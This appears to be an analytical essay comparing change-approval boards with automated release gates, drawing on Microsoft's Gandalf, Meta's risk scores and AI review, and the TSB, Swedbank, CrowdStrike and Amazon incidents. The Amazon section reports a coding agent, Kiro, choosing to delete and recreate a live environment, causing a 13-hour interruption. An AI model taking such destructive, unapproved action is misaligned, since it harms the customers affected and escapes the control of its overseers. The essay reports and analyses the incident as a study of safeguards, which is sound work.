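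An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. A regulated firm may not be able to drop independent approval, but it could randomly assign half of its major changes to the board and half to a single qualified reviewer from another team. It would need about 1,200 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9%. Firms in the FCA's sample made an average of about 3,000 major changes each in 2019, so the average firm could finish within a year. Detecting an effect on rare disasters would take far longer.

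If the firm randomly chooses the route after engineers have submitted a change, both groups will have prepared equally well, and the experiment will measure only what the board catches or coordinates. To measure deterrence as well, the firm would have to randomly assign whole teams to a route in advance and tell them which one.

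## Automated gates at Microsoft and Meta

When an automated gate stops a change partway through its release, engineers can investigate what went wrong on the machines that have already run it, which they can't do when a board rejects a change before release. Microsoft has published figures on changes stopped this way in its cloud service. Meta has published figures for software that predicts, before release, which changes will cause incidents.

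These figures are the most direct evidence that automated gates catch bad changes. But the companies' own employees did the evaluations, and none of the studies compared the gates with an approval board. In almost all the studies, other engineers also reviewed the changes, so the results show what gates add to peer review.

### How Gandalf traces a fault to an update

Microsoft starts more than 300 rollouts a day on Azure, its cloud service, each releasing one update gradually across many machines. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the same name that monitors these rollouts. Azure's release managers had previously relied on emails, approval from several parties, improvised tests and their own experience. Gandalf took over most of that work and cut deployment times by more than half. Engineers still review and test each change before its rollout begins.

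Gandalf collects records of which update reached which machine and when, failures such as crashes and rejected requests, and performance measurements such as memory use. The hard part is working out which update, if any, caused a failure, because hardware breaks all the time and nearly half of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) receive several updates in a day.

Gandalf first groups similar error messages into types of fault. It uses the previous 30 days of data to forecast how often each type should occur in a given hour. If the actual count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast, Gandalf treats it as an anomaly and looks for an update that could explain it.

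Each fault counts as a vote against every update that reached the same machine before the fault occurred. Faults that occurred before an update arrived count in that update's favour. Gandalf combines the two counts into a score:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × log((*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

Here *Pᵢ* is the number of faults in period *i* after the update, and *B* is the number in the 72 hours before it. The sum covers four periods: the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and all the time since the update. Their weights *wᵢ* are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a period counts only if it has more than *B* faults.

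Suppose 40 machines develop a fault within an hour of receiving update X, and only four had it in the previous three days. All four periods then contain 40 faults, and X scores about 30 (15 × log 7.4). Update Y reached the same machines two days earlier, so only its two longest periods contain the 40 faults. If four faults also preceded Y, it scores about 6, which makes X the main suspect.

Gandalf then rules out the update if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. It also gradually lowers the scores of older rollouts, so that a new fault doesn't count against an update from months ago.

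Finally, a classifier determines whether the damage is large enough to stop the rollout, based on how many clusters, machines and customers the fault affects. Microsoft trained this classifier on past cases that the responsible teams had judged. If the classifier rejects the update, the deployment software halts the rollout and the team receives a ticket with the evidence.

Gandalf decides within about five minutes, using data from the hour before and after each update. A slower analysis, which takes about three hours, covers 30 days because some faults appear late. One network update caused crashes that began a day after it arrived, and Gandalf still identified it among many other updates.

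In another case, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that supplies computing power because failures had appeared in a different component. The team said, based on experience, that the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager overrode the gate. Gandalf stopped the rollout again in the next group of regions, and the team then found that its update was at fault. The hypothetical bank's connection limit is a similar problem, since one team's change causes errors in another team's system. Li and colleagues chose this example, though, and they don't say how often overrides were right.

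### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a gate works. Precision is the share of stopped rollouts that were faulty. Recall is the share of faulty rollouts that the gate stopped. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts are faulty, and a gate stops 12, including 9 of the faulty ones. Its precision is 75% (9 of 12) and its recall is 90% (9 of 10). A gate that stopped all 100 would have 100% recall but 10% precision.

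Li and colleagues report results for two kinds of update. For updates to software on the machines that host customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures during 2018, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The recall figure means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, but less damaging updates could have gone undetected without lowering it.

For the services that manage those machines, the published precision is 94.9% and the recall 99.8%. The paper also gives the counts behind these figures, from just over 1,200 decisions:

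| | Faulty update | Sound update |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf stopped it | 37 | 2 |
| Gandalf let it through | 2 | about 1,160 |

The published precision is correct, since 37 of the 39 updates Gandalf stopped were faulty. But Gandalf also caught 37 of 39 faulty updates, so its recall was 94.9%, not the published 99.8%. The published recall appears to be the share of all decisions that were not misses (1 − 2/1,200). With only 39 faulty updates, a long-run recall anywhere from about 83% to 99% would fit the data.

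Even 83% would be impressive. Gandalf also limited the damage from the faults it caught, stopping 99.2% of suspicious rollouts on host machines before they reached the main production regions. However, some customers use the earlier pilot regions, and customers there reported problems in the case of the mistaken override.

Gandalf can only catch faults that show up in its data. It missed one faulty update because the logs were incomplete, and another because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. An update that charged customers the wrong amount without producing an error could pass unnoticed.

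The system also depends heavily on engineers' knowledge. Developers can adjust the weight Gandalf gives to each type of fault, and they had done so for 47% of fault types. Resetting the weights for new faults to the default value reduced recall by 73%. A smaller company may have this knowledge but too little data. Gandalf analyses more than 20 terabytes a day, while the hypothetical bank has ten servers, which is too few for many of these statistical comparisons.

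### Facebook and OANDA

In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) studied two companies that released many small changes and largely let developers decide when each was ready. Facebook, now Meta, is the larger company. OANDA runs a currency trading service and had about 80 developers.

Between 2008 and 2014, Facebook's development staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. The amount of code each developer released stayed about the same, and the number of critical production issues per month stayed almost constant regardless of the number of deployments. According to the study's trend lines, an extra 10,000 deployments in a month came with about four more critical issues, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority.

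So frequent releases didn't lead to a surge of serious failures, even as Facebook grew quickly. But the study can't show how much automated checks contributed, because Facebook also had skilled engineers, required them to take responsibility for their own code, and was improving its infrastructure. Savor and colleagues say they can only guess at the causes.

Facebook also kept people in the process. Developers reviewed each other's code, and a separate release engineering team could reject an update. This team judged the risk of each update, ran extra tests on dangerous ones and looked for conflicts between teams, such as two releases that needed opposite values for the same setting. Approval boards are supposed to find such conflicts. The team automated much of this work, which let it handle more deployments without growing. Savor and colleagues think such a team is valuable wherever reliability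 matters.

Facebook's experience therefore supports faster outside review at least as much as it supports having no outside review. Developers could also choose between a daily and a weekly release during the study period, so releases weren't fully continuous. According to Facebook, the weekly release sometimes contained 10,000 changes by 2016, when the company began moving its website to a nearly continuous process.

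Facebook had no good way for teams to check each other's configuration changes, so a team could make a change that seemed reasonable locally but caused problems elsewhere.

OANDA comes closer to having a comparison group, because it licensed its trading software to several large banks whose policies didn't allow continuous deployment. The banks' customers waited many months for fixes to irritating bugs. Each of the banks' releases contained thousands of changes, and when one failed, engineers had much more trouble finding the cause. This fits DORA's argument about batch size. But OANDA kept no database of failures, so the comparison rests on the authors' impressions, and nobody knows whether the banks' versions failed more or less often.

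OANDA's worst failure shows why the precision of automated tests matters. A faulty release cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Automated tests had detected the bug, but staff ignored them because they produced so many false alarms. Senior managers first responded by calling for a more complicated approval process and a separate testing team. The engineers persuaded them to improve the tests instead and to make the results part of every deployment decision.

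Facebook and OANDA both invested heavily in their tools, with about 5% of Facebook's engineers and 15% of OANDA's working on them. A company that abolishes its change approval board without a similar investment shouldn't expect the same results.

### Meta's risk scores

Gandalf detects faults after a rollout has begun, while Meta also tries to predict them beforehand. Like many companies, Meta used to freeze its code during busy periods such as the holiday shopping season, so most changes had to wait. Meta now scores each change by how likely it is to cause a serious incident, so the company can hold back the riskiest changes and release the rest.

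Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several models on 181,052 past changes, of which about 305 had caused serious incidents. Meta's existing model used about a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touched and whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents. The best new one was a language model that read the change itself, together with its title and test plan. The last column below follows from the size of the test set:

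| Share of changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught by the existing model | Caught by the best language model | Harmless changes held for each harmful one (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | about 110 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | about 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | about 330 |

Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of the harmful ones, so the language model catches four times as many as random selection would. In another part of Meta, it caught 39.4% at the same setting. Yet more than 99% of the changes it flags are harmless, mainly because only 0.17% of changes cause serious incidents. At ING, where such incidents were more common, the best precision was about 5%.

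Meta can tolerate a precision below 1% because it doesn't reject flagged changes permanently. The engineer can wait until the freeze ends, make the change safer or ask a manager for an exception. Meta therefore combines an automated gate with something like external approval for changes flagged as dangerous. All changes still go through peer review and canary tests.

The test used historical data, so nobody held these changes back. It shows which changes the model would have flagged, but not how many incidents Meta would have avoided. A faulty change that waits from Friday to Monday will fail on Monday unless somebody fixes it first. The delay can still be useful, because more engineers are at work on Monday to repair the damage.

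Mockus, Abreu and colleagues compared risk models with human judgement in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025). Meta had earlier asked experts to name the parts of its code where changes were most dangerous. Holding back every change to those parts would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused serious incidents. A model that held back the same share of changes would have caught 60.8%.

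The model clearly outperformed the experts, but the experts had a harder task than a board does. They had to mark whole folders in advance, so their rule would hold back even an edit to a code comment. A board member can read the actual change, and nobody at Meta tested how well experts would do with that information.

The same study also found that changes with more reviewers and changes to more thoroughly tested code were more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues don't conclude that review is harmful. The riskiest changes get the most attention and some still fail, as with the major changes in the FCA's review.

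### Relaxing the code freezes

Meta first tried this approach on a large scale during three days of record traffic in July 2023. The software held back 26% of changes and let the rest through. Engineers released about a third of the held changes by choosing an accepted reason from a list. They asked for special approval for 1% of all changes and received it for 0.28%. The remaining held changes, about 17% of all changes, waited up to three days. Mockus and colleagues report no major incidents during that period.

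Approvers therefore turned down more than 70% of these special requests, whereas the boards in the FCA's review approved over 90% of major changes. Meta's approvers saw only changes that software had already flagged and for which engineers had found no standard justification. Rejecting a change also had little downside, since it could go out a few days later. The approvers evidently weren't rubber-stamping, but we don't know whether they picked the right changes.

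During the following winter's freeze, Meta held back only 16% of changes at first. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went live and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.34).

This result is encouraging, but a comparison of two winters can't show that the risk scores caused the improvement. Meta's tests, traffic or staff may also have changed. The paper doesn't report how many outages there were, and if there were only a few, chance could explain much of the drop. A better test would be to randomly assign teams to either the risk scores or the old freeze during the same winter.

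Meta (2025) later wrote that the scores had helped it eliminate major code freezes. During one important event in 2024, it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". That is roughly consistent with the earlier test, in which the safest half of changes caused about four serious incidents per 10,000, compared with 17 per 10,000 for all changes. Meta was also extending the scores to configuration changes, another large source of incidents, but described that work as less advanced.

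*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model for Amazon's Prime Video, which reached 92.6% precision and 78.8% recall on data from 2024. About 5% of changes there cause incidents. Out of 1,000 changes, the model would flag about 43 for human review, of which 39 would be harmful, and miss 11 harmful ones. The precision is far higher than Meta's, but it will hold in practice only if harmful changes were as rare in the test data as in daily work. The researchers still planned to try the model during live events.

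The unnamed technology company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) has also replaced holiday freezes with a more flexible, risk-based system, while keeping code review, automated tests and canary releases. Its engineers call changes "diffs", as Meta's do, so the company may be Meta rather than a separate example.

### Removing human review from low-risk changes

Meta has since gone further and stopped requiring human review for some changes. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain that AI tools produce code faster than people can review it. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the average change more than doubled in size. Meanwhile, the share of changes that reviewers looked at within 24 hours was falling.

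Meta uses a system called RADAR. It first excludes certain kinds of code, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for which segregation of duties matters. It then checks the change's risk score, and a language model reads the change. The model can approve the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at eight out of ten or higher. The change must also pass automated tests. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a human reviewer.

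RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, and 331,720 of them have gone live. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

The first figure is weaker evidence that human review is unnecessary than it appears, because RADAR deliberately picks safe changes. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about one-eighth the rate of the other half, before any change in how people reviewed them. RADAR's further checks select even safer changes. A fair test would randomly send half of the changes RADAR approved to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. Experts did examine the incidents, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

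Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's limits so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable, but they report a single incident rate for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to complete a change by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes with human review took several times as long. Time spent in review fell by 35%.

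Meta's rules for AI-written changes resemble a decision about an agent's standing permissions. Its coding agent works from "runbooks", which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A runbook's changes can be released without human review only if the runbook has produced enough changes to judge its record, people seldom rejected or reversed them, and none caused a production incident in the previous 60 days.

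Meta limits how many changes a runbook can release each day. The limit ranges from ten to 2,000, and runbooks with a good record can get a higher one. Approved changes wait for a set time before they go live so that a person can still reject them. Meta can pause a runbook that causes trouble, and permanently blocks some that have caused incidents or deal with sensitive code.

A runbook's record covers one narrow task, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle another. But for tasks like deleting unused code, Meta can collect hundreds of results before it removes the human reviewer, and mistakes are usually easy to reverse.

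## Three failures: TSB, Swedbank and CrowdStrike

Microsoft's and Meta's figures are averages over many changes, so they show little about how a serious fault gets past a control. Investigations of single disasters are more useful for that, because the investigators reconstructed who knew what and which checks ran. But these investigations can't be used to estimate how often controls fail, because nobody writes an official report when a board stops a bad release. The FCA's rate of 1.6 incidents per 100 changes is a better guide to frequency.

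A control fails if people apply it and it still lets the fault through. It then needs better information or better tests. A sound control that people bypassed needs enforcement, and one that was missing because nobody extended it to that kind of change needs wider coverage.

At TSB, a British bank, the board of directors examined a risky change and approved it. At Swedbank, in Sweden, staff made a change without taking it to the change advisory board. The security company CrowdStrike released new code in stages, but did not do so for the kind of file that caused its outage.

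### TSB: a board that asked questions and approved

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and rented its computer platform from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which a subsidiary called SABIS would build and run. The most detailed account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks.

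TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app. It transferred most of the rest over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, after which returning to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible. TSB later told a parliamentary committee that the migration was "phased", but the PRA describes it as predominantly a single event.

In September 2017 TSB concluded that it would miss its first target date, 5 November, and in October it adopted a new plan with 15 principles for limiting risk. It departed from three of them to meet the April date: it ran many tests in parallel instead of in sequence, began rehearsals before a clean trial transfer of the data, and dropped a separate round of repeat tests meant to check that new code hadn't broken working functions.

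The board and its sub-committee approved the migration in steps:

| April 2018 | What the directors were told | What they approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | TSB wasn't ready yet, and no department had finished its written confirmation of readiness | Final notice to Lloyds, which gave up TSB's alternative of running a copy of the Lloyds platform |
| 18 April | Eight of twelve confirmations were complete, and eight areas of essential functions still needed a passed test or a workaround | A sub-committee with the power to authorise the migration |
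| 19 April | Staff had fixed the remaining functions or found alternatives, and all the confirmations were complete | The start of the migration |

For the meeting on 18 April, the directors had a 972-page memo, dated 14 April, that recommended going ahead. They also discussed a warning the PRA had sent on 13 April about unfinished functions and possibly inadequate testing, and concluded that TSB had dealt with those concerns.

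One director asked whether the programme had kept to its principles, and executives answered with a short paper on 10 April. The board didn't challenge the missing round of repeat tests, but it asked the executives to confirm that the amount of testing was "appropriate and reasonable". They said they would confirm this on 18 April, the day of the decision. The directors examined what they received, but they accepted assurances on the points that mattered most.

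#### The test that used one data centre

The new platform split customers' requests between two data centres. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy load. That would have taken cash machines out of service for three or four hours, so TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Staff reasoned that if half the equipment could handle the load, all of it certainly could.

That reasoning is sound for capacity, but it doesn't cover how the two data centres work together. After the migration, a customer could log in through one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no valid session for them. Customers saw messages that their session had expired, and at times during the first week online and mobile banking were completely unavailable. People turned to the telephone lines and branches, which had problems of their own and couldn't cope.

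The PRA found that TSB had decided on the smaller test without documenting the decision or taking it to the committee responsible for testing. Staff had therefore bypassed one control, which contributed to the failure of a later one, the board.

The 65-page test report stated that the tests had used one data centre, predicted that live performance would be better, and identified no risk. Department heads relied on a two-page summary, which also identified no risk and reached them at 17:19 on the day before the board's meeting.

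Slaughter and May, the law firm that reviewed the migration for TSB, warns in *Boardroom Essential* (2025) that staff often understate problems as they report them upwards. At TSB the trouble began earlier, because the IT department didn't recognise the smaller test as a risk.

Other assurances were also weaker than they looked. Executives had asked the bank's independent risk team to finish its work by 8 April so that it wouldn't distract people from the preparations. The team supported the migration but noted that its coverage of some of the testing was limited. The board doesn't appear to have discussed that gap. The board's assurance that SABIS was ready was a single paragraph, based on a letter that partly described work SABIS still expected to complete.

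#### What the investigators concluded

Slaughter and May's review found the new platform "was neither stable nor complete", according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*. The firm credited the board with asking pertinent questions but said it had failed to raise certain "common sense challenges". Williams (2019) reported for The Independent that the firm also called the IT head's assessment of readiness "ill-judged".

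TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review. It said the board had relied on nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. It also pointed out that the two data centres were supposed to be identical. A former board member said that, if the findings were right, the decision to test only one data centre "was kept from me" (quoted in Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019).

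Both sides are partly right. The directors couldn't question a decision they hadn't heard about, but they did know that testing had run until days before their meeting and that TSB had departed from its own principles. The PRA likewise found that the board had considered some of the weaknesses and didn't know about others.

The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that TSB also paid customers about £32.7 million in redress.

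#### What might have caught the fault

A reviewer who understood the platform could have asked whether both data centres had run together under a full load, and the answer was in the test report. But more advice would not necessarily have helped. The board already had independent advisers whose job was to help it ask the right questions, and consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the programme.

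A compulsory gate would have relied less on someone thinking to ask the question. TSB could have barred the migration until the platform had passed a load test in the configuration customers would use. It would then have had to accept a few hours without cash machines or postpone the migration. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, saw no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. TSB cautioned that IBM's findings were early hypotheses after three days' work. The full test might still have missed some errors, and the PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to identify some of them.

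A staged release would have limited the number of customers affected. IBM, quoted in Computer Weekly, described another financial organisation that opened its new platform first to project members, then to staff and then to selected groups of customers. TSB had rejected a staged release because of its cost and difficulty, because it believed Lloyds was resistant, and because customers with several products would no longer have seen them in one place.

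The first stage could also have been too small to reveal the problem. TSB's staff pilot and early services hadn't revealed it, even though some of those services already ran in both data centres. At the hypothetical bank, the new connection limit also passes its canary and fails only when more servers use it.

TSB's decision was more like widening an AI agent's permissions than approving an ordinary edit, because the directors had to predict a system's behaviour from other people's reports and couldn't easily reverse the result.

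### Swedbank: a change the board never saw

On 28 April 2022, Swedbank staff changed one of the bank's most important systems to handle new EU sanctions against Russia. Mobile banking, online banking and other critical services depended on it. Somebody entered the wrong parameters, and the system stopped about 1.7 million deposits. Almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, and about 160,000 couldn't make payments. Repairs caused further problems, including 2.1 million delayed payments and some cash deposits that appeared twice.

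According to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, Swedbank's rules required the CAB to assess and approve the change because staff planned to make it outside the bank's usual window. The CAB was supposed to consider what would happen if a change failed and whether its date clashed with salary payments. The change went ahead when most Swedes receive their salaries and pay many of their bills.

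The staff made the change without taking it to the CAB and without a formal request, a risk assessment, a recovery plan or formal approval. The supplier that had developed the system had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the change, but nobody told the supplier that the bank was going ahead.

Swedbank argued that its procedures were adequate and that several departments and its external auditors checked whether staff followed them. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures aren't enough without good checks on compliance, and that none of the bank's controls had caught the deviation. It issued a formal remark and fined the bank SEK 850 million, out of a possible SEK 7.1 billion. Finansinspektionen investigated only this incident, so it treated the violation as a single event, and its decision doesn't show how often Swedbank staff skipped the process.

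#### Weak evidence about boards

Critics of boards often cite this outage. In *Change Control Doesn't Work*, Long (2023) uses it to argue that manual approvals and change meetings don't reduce risk "even when followed to the letter". But Swedbank's staff didn't follow the approval process, and the CAB never saw the change, so the outage is weak evidence about what happens when a board does review one. Long's other evidence, from the FCA and *Accelerate*, is more relevant, though it also has limits.

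For the same reason, Swedbank's failure is weak evidence for boards. The bank said that skipping the process probably slowed its diagnosis and made the damage worse, which is plausible because staff had no recovery plan. But this doesn't show that the CAB would have noticed the wrong parameters.

A better version of the critics' argument is that slow approval tempts people to avoid it. Puppet's survey found such evasion at firms with several layers of approval. But Finansinspektionen doesn't explain why Swedbank's staff went around the process, and haste is not an obvious reason. The bank had until 27 May to report the information the sanctions rules required, so even a two-week wait for the CAB would have left two weeks before the deadline.

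#### Enforcing the process and testing the values

A well-informed reviewer would probably have objected to the date and the missing recovery plan, and might have called the supplier. The reviewer might also have spotted the wrong values if they were in the written request. If an engineer instead mistyped correct values during the change, prior approval would have made no difference.

After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to enforce the change process, and introduced more extensive compulsory annual training. Software that refuses any change without an approved request would have prevented the bypass, but wouldn't by itself have prevented the wrong parameters. To catch those, the bank would have needed an automatic check of the values or a trial on a realistic copy of the system.

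If the system had allowed a gradual release, the bank could have tried the change on 1% of accounts first. At the same failure rate, about 11,000 accounts would have been affected instead of 1.1 million. Finansinspektionen doesn't report whether the system allowed this. Long also recommends monitoring live systems for unauthorised changes, which would help with this kind of failure because a board can review only the changes people bring to it.

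### CrowdStrike: a validator that failed and a staged release that was missing

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code through new releases, but it also sends out smaller files, called Rapid Response Content, with patterns for the existing code to look for.

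CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in a sensor released in February 2024 with a new template for patterns. The file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for five months. Every pattern had a wildcard in field 21, which matches any value, so the sensor never read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one required a particular value in that field. The sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

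Several checks could have caught the mistake:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No tool compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Twelve automated test cases | All of them used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test of the template | The test pattern matched any possible value |
| Content Validator, which checks each file before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
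| The sensor while running | It didn't check whether the list had a 21st item |

The validator is an example of a control that ran but failed. It compared the new file with the template's definition, and they matched because both allowed for 21 fields, but the definition didn't match the code. A human reviewer who shares the author's mistaken belief offers no better protection.

Earlier successes made CrowdStrike more confident. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* reports that three patterns released in April had worked as expected. CrowdStrike's explanation, reprinted by Intelligent Tech Channels, cites earlier testing and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". But none of the earlier patterns had required a value in field 21. TSB had also gained confidence from the services it moved early, which were simpler than those that followed.

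#### Why every customer received the file

CrowdStrike already used staged releases for the sensor's code. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes how a new version went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Neither protection applied to Rapid Response Content. These files were meant to help customers respond quickly to new attacks, which is presumably why CrowdStrike sent them out without stages. The company also classed them as configuration data, not code. The staged release had never covered this kind of change, so nobody bypassed it. Amazon, by contrast, puts configuration through the same pipeline as code. This matters for AI agents because a company can widen an agent's permissions by editing a setting, and strict gates for code may not apply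 to that edit.

CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC. It caused a worldwide outage, affecting 8.5 million Windows devices that were online and received it in the 78 minutes before 05:27, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

An approval board would probably not have caught the fault. A person reading the new pattern would have seen a valid entry in a field that the template allowed. Finding it would have meant comparing the template with the sensor's code, which was a task for whoever reviewed the new template in February.

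Catching the fault with a technical gate would have taken much less insight. If CrowdStrike had required every new file to run on a real Windows machine before release, that machine would have crashed the next time the sensor applied the pattern. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* also criticizes the company for relying on its validator instead of trying the updates on actual computers.

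A staged release would have contained the damage even without that test. A first stage of 1% would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 of the 8.5 million devices, provided CrowdStrike waited long enough to notice them before continuing. Withdrawing a bad file quickly is less useful, because it doesn't restart machines that have already crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew this file after 78 minutes, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

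#### What CrowdStrike changed

By early August 2024, CrowdStrike had corrected the sensor's code to supply 21 values and was preparing to send the correction to older versions. From 27 July, its build tool checked that the number of values supplied matched the number expected. The company also stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list and planned to add further checks to the validator by 19 August.

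CrowdStrike now required its tests to try a specific value in every field of a template, and every new pattern had to pass its own test. Previously, it had stress-tested only an initial pattern when it introduced a template. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its whole development process.

The largest change was to release Rapid Response Content in stages, starting with a canary and pausing after each stage to measure the effects. Customers can also choose when and where to install new patterns. Some computers therefore get protection against a new attack later, and CrowdStrike has to weigh that delay against the risk of a faulty update.

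## Amazon's response to outages linked to AI-assisted changes

Amazon's usual release process combines peer review with automated gates. But in December 2025 an AI agent interrupted one of the company's cloud services, and its actions had not required a second approval. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. The Financial Times linked both episodes to AI tools.

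Amazon disputes much of that reporting. But it added peer review after the December incident, and internal documents describe further rules after the March outages. DORA warns against adding approvals after failures but also recommends peer review, so both Amazon's critics and its defenders can cite DORA's research.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025, can take actions on its user's behalf as well as write code. According to Reuters's February 2026 summary of a Financial Times report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

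Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated AI tools such as Kiro as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, though Amazon normally requires it.

The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer also had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Either somebody authorised the deletion, or that default was off and Kiro had something like a standing permission to change a live system.

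In its statement, Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't mention the figure of 13 hours.

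Amazon also denies the Financial Times's report of a second incident. It first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a later statement, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Neither reply rules out a problem in an internal system.

Amazon's and the newspaper's explanations of the December incident are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show how often a person would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates.

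Afterwards, Amazon added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each action on a live system, or only the access itself. A colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would probably have asked why. If the colleague were approving only the engineer's role, they would have had to notice that it allowed deletion and think of an agent using it that way. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to notice the risk.

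### Four retail incidents in a week

The March outages affected Amazon's online shop, not AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" had caused that outage, according to Fortune (2026).

The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. According to Roytburg, the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference was deleted before the meeting.

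Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying problem was that its systems let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than it should have.

A rule that applies only to AI-written changes would not have covered the wiki case, because the engineer made the change and would be recorded as its author. A reviewer might have caught the mistake if they knew that the wiki was out of date, but not if they relied on it too.

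Reports of the new rules vary. According to Fortune, Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online shop, wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme that required two reviews and documentation of each change to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the measures were meant to last while Amazon strengthened its longer-term safeguards.

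Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". The denial could be true even if Amazon added the 90-day reviews, because those would apply to every change to 335 important systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. The reported rule requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Treadwell proposed it and Amazon never adopted it.

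### DORA's surveys on AI adoption

DORA's surveys had linked AI to less stable software before either episode. RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024) says that in that year's survey of roughly 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. Yet about 75% of respondents said AI made them more productive.

RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Google, suggested that writing code had never been the bottleneck. If changes already wait for review, testing or release, writing them faster only makes the wait longer. DORA itself suspected that AI was making batches of changes larger.

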